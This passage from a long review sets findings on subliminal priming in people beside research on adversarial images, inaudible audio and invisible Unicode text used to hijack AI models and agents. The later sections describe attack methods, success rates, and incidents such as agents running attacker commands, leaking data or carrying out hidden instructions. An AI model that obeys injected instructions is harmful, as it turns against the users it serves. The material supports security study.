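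In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021), Moran, Hughes and colleagues repeated the study with 1,478 participants in 12 laboratories. Olson and Fazio advised on the design, and Olson's laboratory took part. Participants watched for a target Pokémon while one unfamiliar Pokémon appeared with pleasant material and another with unpleasant material. They then chose which characters they preferred and answered questions about what they had noticed.

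The result depended on how the researchers used those answers. The original rule counted participants as aware only if they correctly described both pairings in reply to open questions. This excluded 9% of participants, and the rest showed a small effect, with a Hedges's g of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). In samples of this size, g is practically the same as d. Moran and colleagues had also planned three broader definitions of awareness, which excluded 28% to 49% of participants. The effects under those definitions were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, none of them reliably above zero.

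One of the broader rules counted anyone as aware who mentioned any systematic pairing. It removed 333 more people than the original rule did. A rough calculation shows what those people contributed. If the 1,340 participants who passed the original rule averaged 0.12 and the 1,007 who passed the broader one averaged 0.05, the 333 between them must have averaged

(1,340 × 0.12 − 1,007 × 0.05) / 333 ≈ 0.33

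This matches the 0.33 that Moran and colleagues found among everyone the broader rule classed as aware. Most of the effect in apparently unaware participants could therefore have come from people who noticed something but described it incompletely.

The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive. A direct comparison found no reliable difference between the results under the four rules. Participants also answered the questions after the preference test, so some may have noticed the pairing and then forgotten it. Even the most favourable figure is small. In this design, an effect of 0.12 means that about 55% of people lean the expected way, and an effect of 0.03 means 51%. Moran and colleagues calculate that a study would need 547 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, and 8,723 to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

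### Two attempts to add up the evidence

Studies of brands, anchors and cartoon characters are a small part of the research on priming and behaviour. The best-known experiments exposed people to words about old age, money or God and then measured how fast they walked or how much they gave away. Two groups of researchers have pooled the results of priming studies in different ways and reached opposite conclusions.

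Dai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 359 published and unpublished studies that exposed people incidentally to a word or image and then measured their behavior. The average effect was d = 0.38. Most of these primes were plainly visible. The average was 0.43 for the 141 effects from subliminal primes (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.51) and 0.37 for visible ones, but the difference was not significant. The published version (2023) includes 351 studies and 136 subliminal effects.

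If these numbers are accurate, people respond to words they cannot see about as strongly as to words they can. That would be surprising, since experiments on categorising words and digits found more priming when primes were easier to see. Selective publication could explain the similarity. An experiment with 30 people in each group reaches significance only if the observed d is above about 0.5. If researchers and journals mostly publish significant results, small studies will report effects of around that size for both kinds of prime, whatever the true effects are.

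Dai and colleagues found signs of such selection. Published effects averaged 0.40 and unpublished ones 0.29, and small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones. They applied several corrections, which disagree widely:

| Treatment of all primes, seen and unseen | Estimated d |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.38 |
| Severe selection against non-significant results only | 0.28 |
| Adjustment for small studies, curved version | 0.20 |
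| Severe selection against everything but significant positive results | 0.06 |
| Adjustment for small studies, straight-line version | −0.02 |

Dai and colleagues trust the higher estimates more, but the truth seems likely to lie nearer the bottom of the table. They argue that the straight-line adjustment performs poorly when effects vary a lot, and that their data include negative effects, which would be missing if researchers had kept only positive results. But a few published negative results do not show that researchers were as willing to report them as positive ones. Someone who expects the word "win" to improve test scores has little reason to welcome a significant decline. Dai and colleagues report these corrections for all primes and for two kinds of content, but not for subliminal primes separately, so it is unknown how much of the 0.43 would remain after correction.

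Only three of the 230 reports that Dai and colleagues collected described preregistered studies, in which researchers fix their plans in advance. These studies contributed 13 effects, with an average of 0.02 (−0.21 to 0.24). Dai and colleagues call this too little evidence to be decisive. They add that most of these studies were replications, that people who design replications also make choices that can produce a null result, and that journals may now prefer to publish null results.

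Replication Index's *Priming* argues that averaging many biased studies preserves their bias, and that a collection made up mainly of visible primes cannot establish influence without awareness. It also objects to calling effects "robust" when they vary so much. Dai and colleagues estimate that, beyond sampling error, the true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.39. A new experiment of the same general kind could therefore have a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.1, which gives researchers little idea of what to expect.

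Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, pooled 70 close replications of 49 findings and left out the original studies. The replications had more than 30,000 participants, roughly ten times as many as the original experiments. The 18 replications that included a researcher from the original study had an average effect of d = 0.40, and 12 of them succeeded. None of the 52 replications by independent teams produced a significant effect in the expected direction, and their average effect was 0.002, with a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.03.

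Those 52 results look very much like what chance alone would give. If none of the effects existed, about one of the 52 should still have reached significance in the expected direction by luck, and there is about a 27% chance that none would. The failed replications had a median of 132 participants. If the true effect were 0.38, a study of that size would detect it about 59% of the time, so many of the 52 should have succeeded.

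Defenders of priming explain the gap between the two groups by saying that priming depends on subtle features of the setting, which the original researchers know how to create. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers worked on the 52 independent replications, and that they would have had to spoil the effect by accident in all 52. Of the 12 successful replications, 11 were not preregistered, which leaves room for flexible analysis. The comparison cannot prove which explanation is right for any particular study, but other people would have little use for an effect that only the original researchers can produce.

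This synthesis also mixes seen and unseen primes, and visibility is not among the six characteristics that Mac Giolla and colleagues compared, so its estimate of 0.002 does not measure subliminal influence. It does show how unreliable the original literature, which supplied most of the subliminal effects behind the 0.43, was as a whole.

### Effects that last

Some experiments have found unconscious effects that last longer than the few hundred milliseconds usually assumed. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013) found that familiar logos, such as McDonald's, still influenced responses more than five seconds later.

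*Study: Subliminal influence has more longevity than researchers originally thought* (Shemanski, 2017) describes a study in which Ruch and colleagues reported much longer-lasting effects. They flashed pairs of faces and occupations too briefly for participants to notice. After 15 or 25 minutes, participants saw the same faces, this time visibly, and judged whether each person had a high or low income. The hidden occupations influenced their answers. A second experiment used pairs of foreign words and translations. Twenty minutes later, the hidden pairs influenced participants' decisions about whether a translation was correct.

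If these results hold, they go beyond ordinary priming, because participants had to link two things they had not consciously seen and remember the link for up to 25 minutes. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* lists other experiments with broadly similar findings. In some, people developed bodily signs of arousal in response to unseen stimuli that had repeatedly preceded an electric shock. In others, people did better at a task when unseen cues predicted which action would be rewarded.

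Smarandescu and Shimp's brand effect, by contrast, was gone after 15 minutes. The tasks may explain the difference. People judging a stranger's income from a photograph have little to go on, so even a faint memory can decide their answer, but when people choose a drink, a faint memory would have to outweigh their existing tastes and habits. The shock experiments also repeatedly paired the stimuli with something unpleasant, which a flashed advertisement does not do. Unseen stimuli could therefore leave long-lasting traces yet have very little influence on everyday choices. Firmer conclusions would require independent teams to repeat Ruch and colleagues' experiments with the stricter awareness tests that psychologists now recommend.

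Sellers of subliminal self-help tapes promised the most lasting effects of all, such as better memory or higher self-esteem. The tapes play music or the sound of waves over spoken messages that the listener cannot hear. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published double-blind tests of such tapes. They gave some volunteers a memory tape labelled as a self-esteem tape and others the reverse, so neither the volunteers nor the experimenters who dealt with them knew which messages each person was getting. After about a month of use, the hidden messages had not produced the promised improvement, but many volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label named. Customers' reports of improvement are therefore poor evidence that the hidden messages work, because the label can produce the same belief.

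### How large an effect the evidence leaves room for

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. It can show how large the effect might still be, and the upper end of a confidence interval is a convenient measure of that:

| Evidence | Average effect | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen anchors, both replications | about 0 | 0.22 |
| Unnoticed pairings, original awareness rule | 0.12 | 0.20 |
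| Unnoticed pairings, rule that excluded most people | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Priming of behaviour, independent replications, seen and unseen primes | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Priming of behaviour, subliminal primes, no correction for bias | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The last row differs from the rest, and it is the only one that relies mainly on original studies without preregistration. Without it, a d of about 0.2 is a reasonable upper bound on the average influence of an unseen stimulus on a choice or judgement made soon afterwards. The true figure is probably much closer to zero. The bound must be higher for brand names flashed to thirsty people, because the best replication is small. Even if Huestegge's 146 participants had shown a difference of exactly zero, the interval around it would have reached about 0.3.

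In a yes-or-no choice, a d of 0.2 would move someone from 50% to about 59%. If 20% of a cinema audience would buy popcorn anyway, an effect at the upper bound would raise that to about 26%, an increase of roughly a third. Under the same assumption, Vicary's claimed increase of 57.7% for popcorn would need a d of about 0.34, but the 18.1% claimed for Coca-Cola would need only 0.12, which is below the upper bound. An effect of 0.05, closer to what Moran and colleagues found under their stricter rules, would raise the share of buyers from 20% to 21.5%.

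Unseen stimuli would probably have less effect in a cinema than in the laboratory. The experiments on brands and anchors showed the stimulus at least ten times to people who were watching the right part of the screen. Participants usually had to make a decision within minutes, often with no strong reason to prefer one option over another.

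## Small changes to images and sounds that control models

An unseen word or number shifts people's choices slightly at most. Faint changes to an image can shift a model's output much more, because an attacker can calculate which changes affect it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model that only adds up weighted pixel values.

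### How many small changes add up

Suppose a model decides whether a picture shows a cat by multiplying each colour value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adding the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The higher the score, the more confident the model is that it sees a cat. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε should raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. This perturbation is ε·sign(w), where sign(w) is +1 or −1 for each value. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total rise is

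ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the weights have an average size of 0.001. With ε = 2/255, a change of two steps out of 255, the score rises by

(2/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 1.18

Each value contributes less than 0.00001 to this total. If the score is a log-odds, a rise of 1.18 raises the probability of "cat" from 50% to about 77%. At ε = 16/255, a common limit in attacks on agents, the rise is about 9.4, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against "cat" into more than 100 to 1 in favour.

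Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value goes up or down by 2/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When all the weights are the same size, this shift is about 0.003, and the calculated pattern's shift is 388 times as large. That ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image.

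Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They tested it on a model of this simple kind that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The perturbation raised the error rate to 99%. The ε was a quarter of the full range of pixel values, so the change was easy to see, although people could still read the digits.

### Gradients and transfer

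A deep network passes its input through many layers, so it has no single weight for each pixel value. But for any given image, an attacker can calculate how much a slight increase in each value would change the output. This list of numbers is the gradient, and near that image it acts like w. Developers calculate gradients in much the same way to train a network, but they adjust the network's weights instead of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, depending on the sign of its number in the gradient. On one photograph, changing the values by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can store changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier.

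A one-step attack relies on a linear approximation of the network, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found this approximation less accurate in the attack's direction than in random directions. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), one-step attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for every limit ε from 2 to 32, so raising the limit sixteenfold helped the attacker very little. Later attacks usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

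The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. With a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, the attacker picks a sentence or command and uses the gradient to make each of its tokens more probable.

Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. An attacker without the weights can build the perturbation on a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they reported that one altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or training data. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), transfer is easiest between networks of the same design, harder between different designs, and hardest between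 networks trained for different tasks.

The linear model shows why a perturbation built on one model can work on another that resembles it only slightly. Suppose that two models have weights of equal size whose signs agree for 55% of the pixel values. A perturbation built on the first model pushes the second model's score in the intended direction at 55% of the values and in the opposite direction at 45%. The net shift is a tenth of the original, about 0.12, but still nearly 40 times the shift from random noise. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a network's error rate was 89.4% with perturbations built on the network itself and 40.9% with perturbations built on a related network.

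### Images that redirect agents

A shopping agent typically receives a screenshot and a labelled list of the items it can click. It replies with a short explanation and a command such as "click 21". A dishonest seller would want the agent to pick a particular product whatever else is on the page.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested such an attack, called WebMirage. The attacker controls one image on the page, such as a product thumbnail or a profile photo, and may change its colour values by up to 16/255. The attacker cannot alter the page's code or text and does not know what the user will ask for. The attacker does have full access to the agent's software and the model's weights before posting the image, as anyone does when both are public.

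An item's number and neighbours can change each time the page loads, so Han and colleagues calculated each perturbation over many simulated versions of the page. They also aimed it only at the part of the reply that the software acts on, not the explanation around it. The second change alone raised average success from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The experiment used six vision-language models and covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop. On the public sites, the researchers swapped in the altered image only in their own browser, so no customers saw it. They kept only tasks in which the agent had finished the job and chosen an item other than the attacker's when shown the original image. With the altered image, the agent clicked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average.

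The researchers followed one agent, SeeAct, to the end of its tasks. It clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of them and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. When the altered image was irrelevant to the user's request, agents chose it at most 3% of the time. The models were small, with 4 to 34 billion parameters, and most came out in 2023 or 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current agents would behave.

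An advertiser can fill its space on the page with any picture. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker a square about 300 pixels wide, roughly a tenth of the screenshot. An image generator guided by the target model's gradient redrew the square, and the attack then adjusted the darkest pixels by up to 16/255. Preparing one image took about an hour of computing.

Attackers with full access to the model used a picture containing no readable instruction to control SeeAct on 163 tasks based on stored screenshots of real websites. SeeAct chose exactly the action the attacker wanted 70.2% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model behind it. Another agent, OpenClaw, did so 98.5% of the time. A readable instruction placed in the same square worked on SeeAct at most 27% of the time.

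These attacks can do more harm when an agent can type commands into a computer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, placed a 700-by-500-pixel image on web pages that agents visited during harmless tasks, such as preparing to install a program. The image was meant to make the agent open a terminal, a window for typing commands, and enter a command the attacker had chosen. Some commands copied the user's private login key to another folder, and others changed settings or stopped a service.

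The researchers ran 600 cases on five models and measured success at three points. The model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer changed in 20.3%. One model produced the intended change in 55.8% of its cases. Another wrote the command every time but never produced the change. In some successful runs, the agent carried out the command and then went back to the user's job. All the user's jobs required a terminal, which may have made the attack easier.

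### What a person would notice

None of these three studies tested whether people can tell an attacked page from a clean one. Liu and colleagues' image is plainly visible. It takes up a large part of the page, and its colours may differ from those of the starting picture by about 32/255. A visitor would probably take it for an odd illustration and would have no way of knowing that it stood for a command.

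The pictures in MIRAGE are meant to look plausible. Dai, Ma and colleagues showed 30 people ten pairs of screenshots each, one with MIRAGE and one with another attack, and asked which looked malicious. They write that people chose MIRAGE eight times, but the counts in their table add up to 22 out of 300. With either count, the test shows only that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than the competing attacks, which included pop-ups and noise across the whole screen. The researchers also found that MIRAGE can stand out on a simple, light background.

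WebMirage comes closest to being imperceptible, since it only adjusts an existing photo. But in two other studies, volunteers looking for altered images caught 42% and 88% of them at WebMirage's limit of 16/255. A shopper glancing at a thumbnail would probably catch fewer. When Han and colleagues halved the limit to 8/255, average success on retail sites fell from 93.8% to 73.2%. They did not test 4/255, the limit at which volunteers in one of the two detection studies could only guess.

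### Commands that people do not hear

An attacker using sound can exploit either the microphone or the model. A microphone's output includes a small part that depends on the square of the incoming sound, so a signal too high-pitched for people to hear can turn into ordinary speech inside the device. The voice assistant then responds as it would to any clear spoken command.

Researchers began using this effect against voice assistants in the late 2010s. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attack, DolphinAttack, that needed special ultrasonic equipment, and a later one, NUIT, that worked with ordinary loudspeakers. *SUAD* (2025) sent inaudible commands through solid surfaces.

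These earlier attacks mostly delivered short commands. Ling and colleagues sent longer spoken prompts designed to make language models answer requests they should refuse. They played the prompts through a loudspeaker one metre from an iPhone and gave the transcript to the models. In the most successful versions, GLM-4-Air failed to refuse 94% of the time and Grok-4 78% of the time. Moving the loudspeaker four metres away lowered Grok-4's rate only to 76%.

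They also ran a proper awareness test. Thirty-two people heard the same background sound with and without the hidden speech, then said which of the two a third recording matched. In five settings, from a quiet room to a busy street, they were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The reported significance levels imply about 190 answers per setting, so across all five, the group's true accuracy is unlikely to have been above about 53%.

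This is much better evidence of imperceptibility than any of the image studies offer. A few participants could still have heard something. They were aged 21 to 63, and younger people can usually hear higher pitches.

An attacker can also add a perturbation to a recording that people can hear, as with a photo. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take in sound directly. The attacker controls only the recording that a user asks about, such as a meeting or a song, and does not know the question. The researchers shaped the perturbation to resemble the echo of a room. They tested 13 openly available models with questions they had not used in preparing the recordings. On average, the attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal. Some recordings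 made the model refuse the user's request, pass on a fraudulent link, or email the user's calendar to a stranger.

Chen and colleagues then took recordings that had worked on their own copies of the models and played them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings worked 14% to 98% of the time, depending on the agent and the goal.

The study had no human listeners to test its title's claim that these changes are imperceptible. The perturbation had roughly a thousandth of the recording's power, measured against a copy to which the researchers had already added a natural echo. Someone who knew the original might therefore notice more echo, though few people would find that suspicious.

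### What limits these attacks

Success depends heavily on how the altered material reaches the model and on which model receives it:

| Change in conditions | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Image fills 2% of the screenshot instead of 10% (Han and colleagues) | 97.4% | 62.8% |
| Image appears in new positions with new neighbours (Han and colleagues) | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| Patch moves away from its planned position (Liu and colleagues) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 96 |
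| 15 altered seconds in a ten-minute recording instead of a one-minute one (Chen and colleagues) | 97% | 58% |
| Perturbation built on LLaVA meets GPT-5.4 (Dai, Ma and colleagues) | 90.4% | 8.4% |

A small image gives the attacker fewer values to change, so the small changes add up to less, as in the linear model. Similarly, the altered part of a long recording has less effect because there is more unaltered sound around it. When Chen and colleagues altered 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording instead of 15, the success rate rose again to 89%.

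Resizing an image blends neighbouring pixels, which can erase an attacker's changes. For example, if an attacker raises two values in a block of four pixels and lowers the other two by the same amount, software that shrinks the image by averaging each block removes the change. Dai, Ma and colleagues report that MIRAGE works less well when an agent uses a different screen resolution, but give no figures. Compression also rounds off fine detail, though WebMirage still succeeded 75.2% of the time after JPEG compression.

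The two results on moving an image differ because the attackers prepared their patterns differently. Liu and colleagues built their patch for one exact position, and it failed at all eight nearby positions they tried. Han and colleagues calculated theirs over many page layouts, so it usually still worked after being moved. The same approach can cover different sizes, crops and viewing angles, but it takes more computing, and a pattern that must work in every version may be less effective in each one. An attacker also has to foresee the variations. In Liu and colleagues' live tests, the browser's rendering and cropping disturbed some patterns. Sound in a room seems less sensitive to position. Turning the loudspeaker in *Sirens' Whisper* side-on to the microphone reduced success on Grok-4 only from 78% to 70%.

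Attacking a model from a different family is a more serious obstacle. WebMirage images made for one model usually worked on closely related models, such as successive versions of the same model, with success rates from 81.2% to 93.5%. Between model families, the rate was only 4.5% to 23.8%. The perturbation still made the attacker's command more probable in every model tested, but usually not by enough to change where the model clicked.

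MIRAGE images built on the open model LLaVA worked 8.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The better of two versions of readable instructions worked 13.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 12.3% on Gemini. Disguising the instruction therefore raised the attacker's success rate little or not at all against these commercial models.

Transferred perturbations can still work on closed models. Zhao and colleagues used them to make GPT-6 Luna misdescribe photographs. This is easier than controlling an agent, because a description can count as a success if it roughly matches the attacker's picture, while an agent has to produce one exact command. Some companies also release open versions of the models behind their commercial products, which gives attackers similar models to practise on. The recordings that worked on Microsoft's and Mistral's voice agents were made using such open models.

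## Text that reaches the model but is never shown to the person

Writing text that software will read but a person will not see is much easier than attacking an image. Image attacks usually need a copy of the target model and a lot of computing, and people may still notice the result. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates hidden text with a small file. Most browsers show the file as a pair of square brackets with nothing between them, but a program that lists its characters finds twelve more, which spell the blog's name.

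A screen shows one program's interpretation of a file. A browser leaves out comments, applies colours and sizes, and draws nothing for characters that have no visible form. Other software can skip these steps when it extracts the text, and an AI model receives whatever that software passes on. The display can also vary between programs. Some Language Log readers, whose software had misidentified the file's format, saw a row of garbled symbols instead of a gap. Mark Liberman suggested in reply that it would be safer if browsers always displayed invisible characters as gibberish.

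### A strong signal without a display

Any effect of a subliminal stimulus must come from the little that gets past the mask, whereas a model usually receives undisplayed text in full.

The closest human counterpart is an assistant who opens a manager's post and finds a page that the manager never sees. The assistant can obviously read the page, so the important question is whether they act on it. The manager can't object to a request they don't know about. A model's response to an undisplayed instruction likewise depends mostly on what affects its response to any instruction, such as the wording, the user's task and the model's training.

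### Where the text can be

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that most programs do not display. One group of these duplicates the letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard. It was meant for labelling the language of a text, and its main legitimate use now is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. If someone adds these characters to ordinary text, a person sees only the ordinary text, but the model also receives tokens for the invisible characters. Cisco explains that the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens, splits each invisible character into pieces from which the model can recover the letter it duplicates.

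An author can also hide ordinary text from readers through styling, for example by making it tiny or transparent, matching its color to the background, or placing it beyond the edge of the page. Text extraction usually ignores styling, so the model receives a normal sentence that needs no decoding. The Decoder describes how Kevin Roose, a New York Times writer, changed chatbots' answers with white text on a website.

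Web pages also come with comments, descriptions for search engines, and headers, which are technical information that a server sends with the page. People see these only if they look for them. A model receives them if its software passes on the raw file, but software that converts the page to plain text normally discards comments and headers.

Agents that work from screenshots are exposed instead to the faint text that Chaikin and Sahib studied. If letters differ from their background by a few steps out of 255 in color value, a person may see a plain area, while a vision-language model or text-recognition software may be able to read them. Of these routes, faint text is the most like a subliminal stimulus because the signal itself is weak. Resizing or compressing the screenshot could erase the text.

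Finally, a server can send agents a different page from the one it sends people. Each request carries some information about the program making it, which the server can use to choose its reply. A person who opens the same address to check what the agent read would see a harmless page. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* found that some assistants, including Perplexity and Mistral, identify themselves openly when they fetch a page, which would make them easy to single out. Others look more like ordinary visitors.

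Researchers know little about how often sites serve injections only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues note that their web archive would miss such injections. When they reloaded pages with injections in the body text, about a third of those injections were gone. The site owners may have removed them, or the servers may have sent different content to the researchers' automated browser.

### Invisible characters and the companies' responses

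On 11 January 2024, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, publicly demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that used invisible characters. The pasted text looked simple but contained a hidden instruction that made ChatGPT create an image, according to *ASCII Smuggler Tool* on Embrace The Red, the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger spent much of the next two years testing other products for the same weakness.

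Attackers can also use invisible characters to leak information. Rehberger showed in 2024 that a hidden instruction could make Microsoft's Copilot put private data into a link using characters the user could not see. Anyone who clicked the link would send the data to the attacker.

By 2025 the targets included coding agents, which can change files and run programs. Rehberger planted a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue, a public note describing work needed on a piece of software. The visible text asked for a harmless comment in the code. Google's agent Jules copied in the whole issue, added a function that only the hidden text had requested, and ran the result. Jules's proposed plan listed the extra function, so the user could have caught it, but in one demonstration Jules approved the plan automatically. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* gives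 no success rate and notes that the model did not always pick up the hidden text.

Rehberger's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, reported a similar attack on Amazon's coding assistant, which had over a million downloads and ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude sometimes refused to follow the invisible text. Adding a short visible phrase that asked the assistant to decode the invisible text made the attack more reliable, but an attentive reader could notice the phrase.

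The companies disagreed about who was responsible for fixing this. OpenAI blocked the characters in ChatGPT and later for developers using its models. Amazon fixed its assistant about a month after Rehberger's report, without a public advisory. According to Embrace The Red's *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions*, Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a security risk in 2024, which left the makers of each application to deal with it.

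Google accepted Rehberger's report as a valid bug in February 2024, but in August 2025 Rehberger found that Gemini still followed hidden text. According to BeyondMachines, when the security company FireTail reported the weakness again that September, Google called it social engineering and declined to fix it. That description suits an attacker who persuades someone to paste in doctored text, but it fits Jules less well because the agent collected the text itself while doing a routine job.

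### How often models follow invisible text

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often it does, using 30 trivia questions. Each question had an obvious correct answer and contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, to reply with a different word. The study used two encodings for the instruction and collected 8,308 answers from five models. In half of the conditions, the models had a tool for running Python code, which they could use to decode the characters.

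The instructions around the question also varied. Some gave no hint of hidden content, some mentioned that the characters were there and carried an instruction, and some explained exactly how to decode them. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over all these conditions:

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
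| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages greatly overstate what an attacker could achieve with a planted document alone, because three quarters of the conditions included a hint. Without hints or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both the tool and hints, it reached 98% to 100%, but only for the most susceptible combinations.

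Graves therefore treats the high rates as a measure of whether models can decode the text. They are weaker evidence about whether models will follow a stranger's instruction, since a model could easily take a prompt that announces a hidden instruction as a request to carry it out. An attacker would have to supply that hint, perhaps in the description of a tool the agent uses. Rehberger's visible phrase for Amazon Q was a hint of this kind.

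The models also differed in which encoding they followed more often. With hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of instructions in one encoding and almost none in a second. Claude Opus 4 followed 48% to 68% in the first and 100% in the second. Graves suspects that differences between the companies' tokenizers explain this but did not test it.

Graves also compared a plain hidden request with one that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. The aggressive wording lowered the success rate from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. The aggressive version always came with full decoding rules, while the plain one often came with partial hints or none, so Sonnet's increase could be due to the extra decoding help. The decreases for the other two are more convincing because they occurred despite that help.

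Gemini was not among the five models, so these results do not contradict Rehberger's experience with Jules. Even a 1% rate would matter to an attacker who could expose thousands of agents to the same text.

Invisible characters can affect a model even when they don't encode a message. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) added hundreds of them to harmful questions that models are trained to refuse. They searched for strings of these characters that made the model more likely to begin a compliant answer, much as attackers search for image perturbations. Each question looked the same on screen with or without the string.

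The tests covered 50 questions on four small open models from 2023 and 2024. Invisible strings found by search produced harmful answers to 80% of the questions on Llama 3.1 and 98% to 100% on the other three. Without added characters, the rate was 12% on Mistral and zero on the rest. Random invisible strings raised the rate on the weaker models, to 28% on Mistral and 16% on Vicuna. These figures allow for repeated attempts at each question. The search also requires the model's probabilities for its next word, and planting a document does not reveal these.

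Gao and colleagues also report 100% success at prompt injection on all four models. In that test, the injected instruction was visible and only the string that made it effective was hidden. The task was to label a message as spam or not, and the researchers searched for a string that would make the reply begin with "Spam". The attack had to produce only that one word, which is far easier than making an agent carry out a series of actions.

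### Hidden instructions on the web

Most injections on the web use none of these characters. Of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, just over half were in headers, and most of the rest were in the page's text or in data meant for search engines. The researchers classed 87% as hidden, and only 236 were clearly visible when they opened the pages.

That figure may be slightly too high. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast fell below a common accessibility standard or if it lay outside the visible part of the page. People can often read such low-contrast text, and they might scroll to text outside the visible part. But the hidden passages in the page's text met about three of the ten criteria on average, so most were probably hard to find.

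By contrast, *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that plainly visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's monitoring data, at 37.8%. One example is an instruction in the footer of a fake betting site, where few visitors would read it. Khodayari and colleagues might have classed the same footer as hidden, which could explain part of the difference.

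Injections are rare overall. In the main archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about one page in 124,000 contained one. This is a minimum, because they looked for known English phrases. Most of the injections were crude. Nearly a quarter told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, many others tried to keep AI systems from collecting a site's content, and only 13 tried to extract secrets.

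Google scanned the same public archive and also found mostly pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few pages contained commands to delete the user's files, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be very few pages.

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a more serious attempt, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden instructions, each telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The attacker hid them in various places, presumably hoping that one would get through. Unit 42 knows of no case in which this kind of attack has fooled a working review system.

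The success rates for web injections are also low, but they are hard to interpret. Khodayari and colleagues reported 8% for small models summarising pages as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes headers and comments, so some of those models may never have received the injection. When the researchers gave all their models the raw page instead, about a quarter of the trials failed, mainly because the input was too long. A failed trial counts as no compliance, but it doesn't show that the model would have resisted. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

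In June 2026, Search Engine World ran a small test of consumer AI assistants, using a review page for fictitious earbuds that contained an off-screen instruction to praise them. Nine assistants fetched the page. Mistral added the praise to its answer, along with a tag that appeared only in the hidden text, while Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the manipulation. Almost all the assistants were tested only once, and one success in nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%. The page also contained a visible, unsupported claim that the battery soon failed. This claim misled more assistants than the hidden instruction did, with four of the eight that answered from the page repeating it as fact.

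### Emails that hide words from filters

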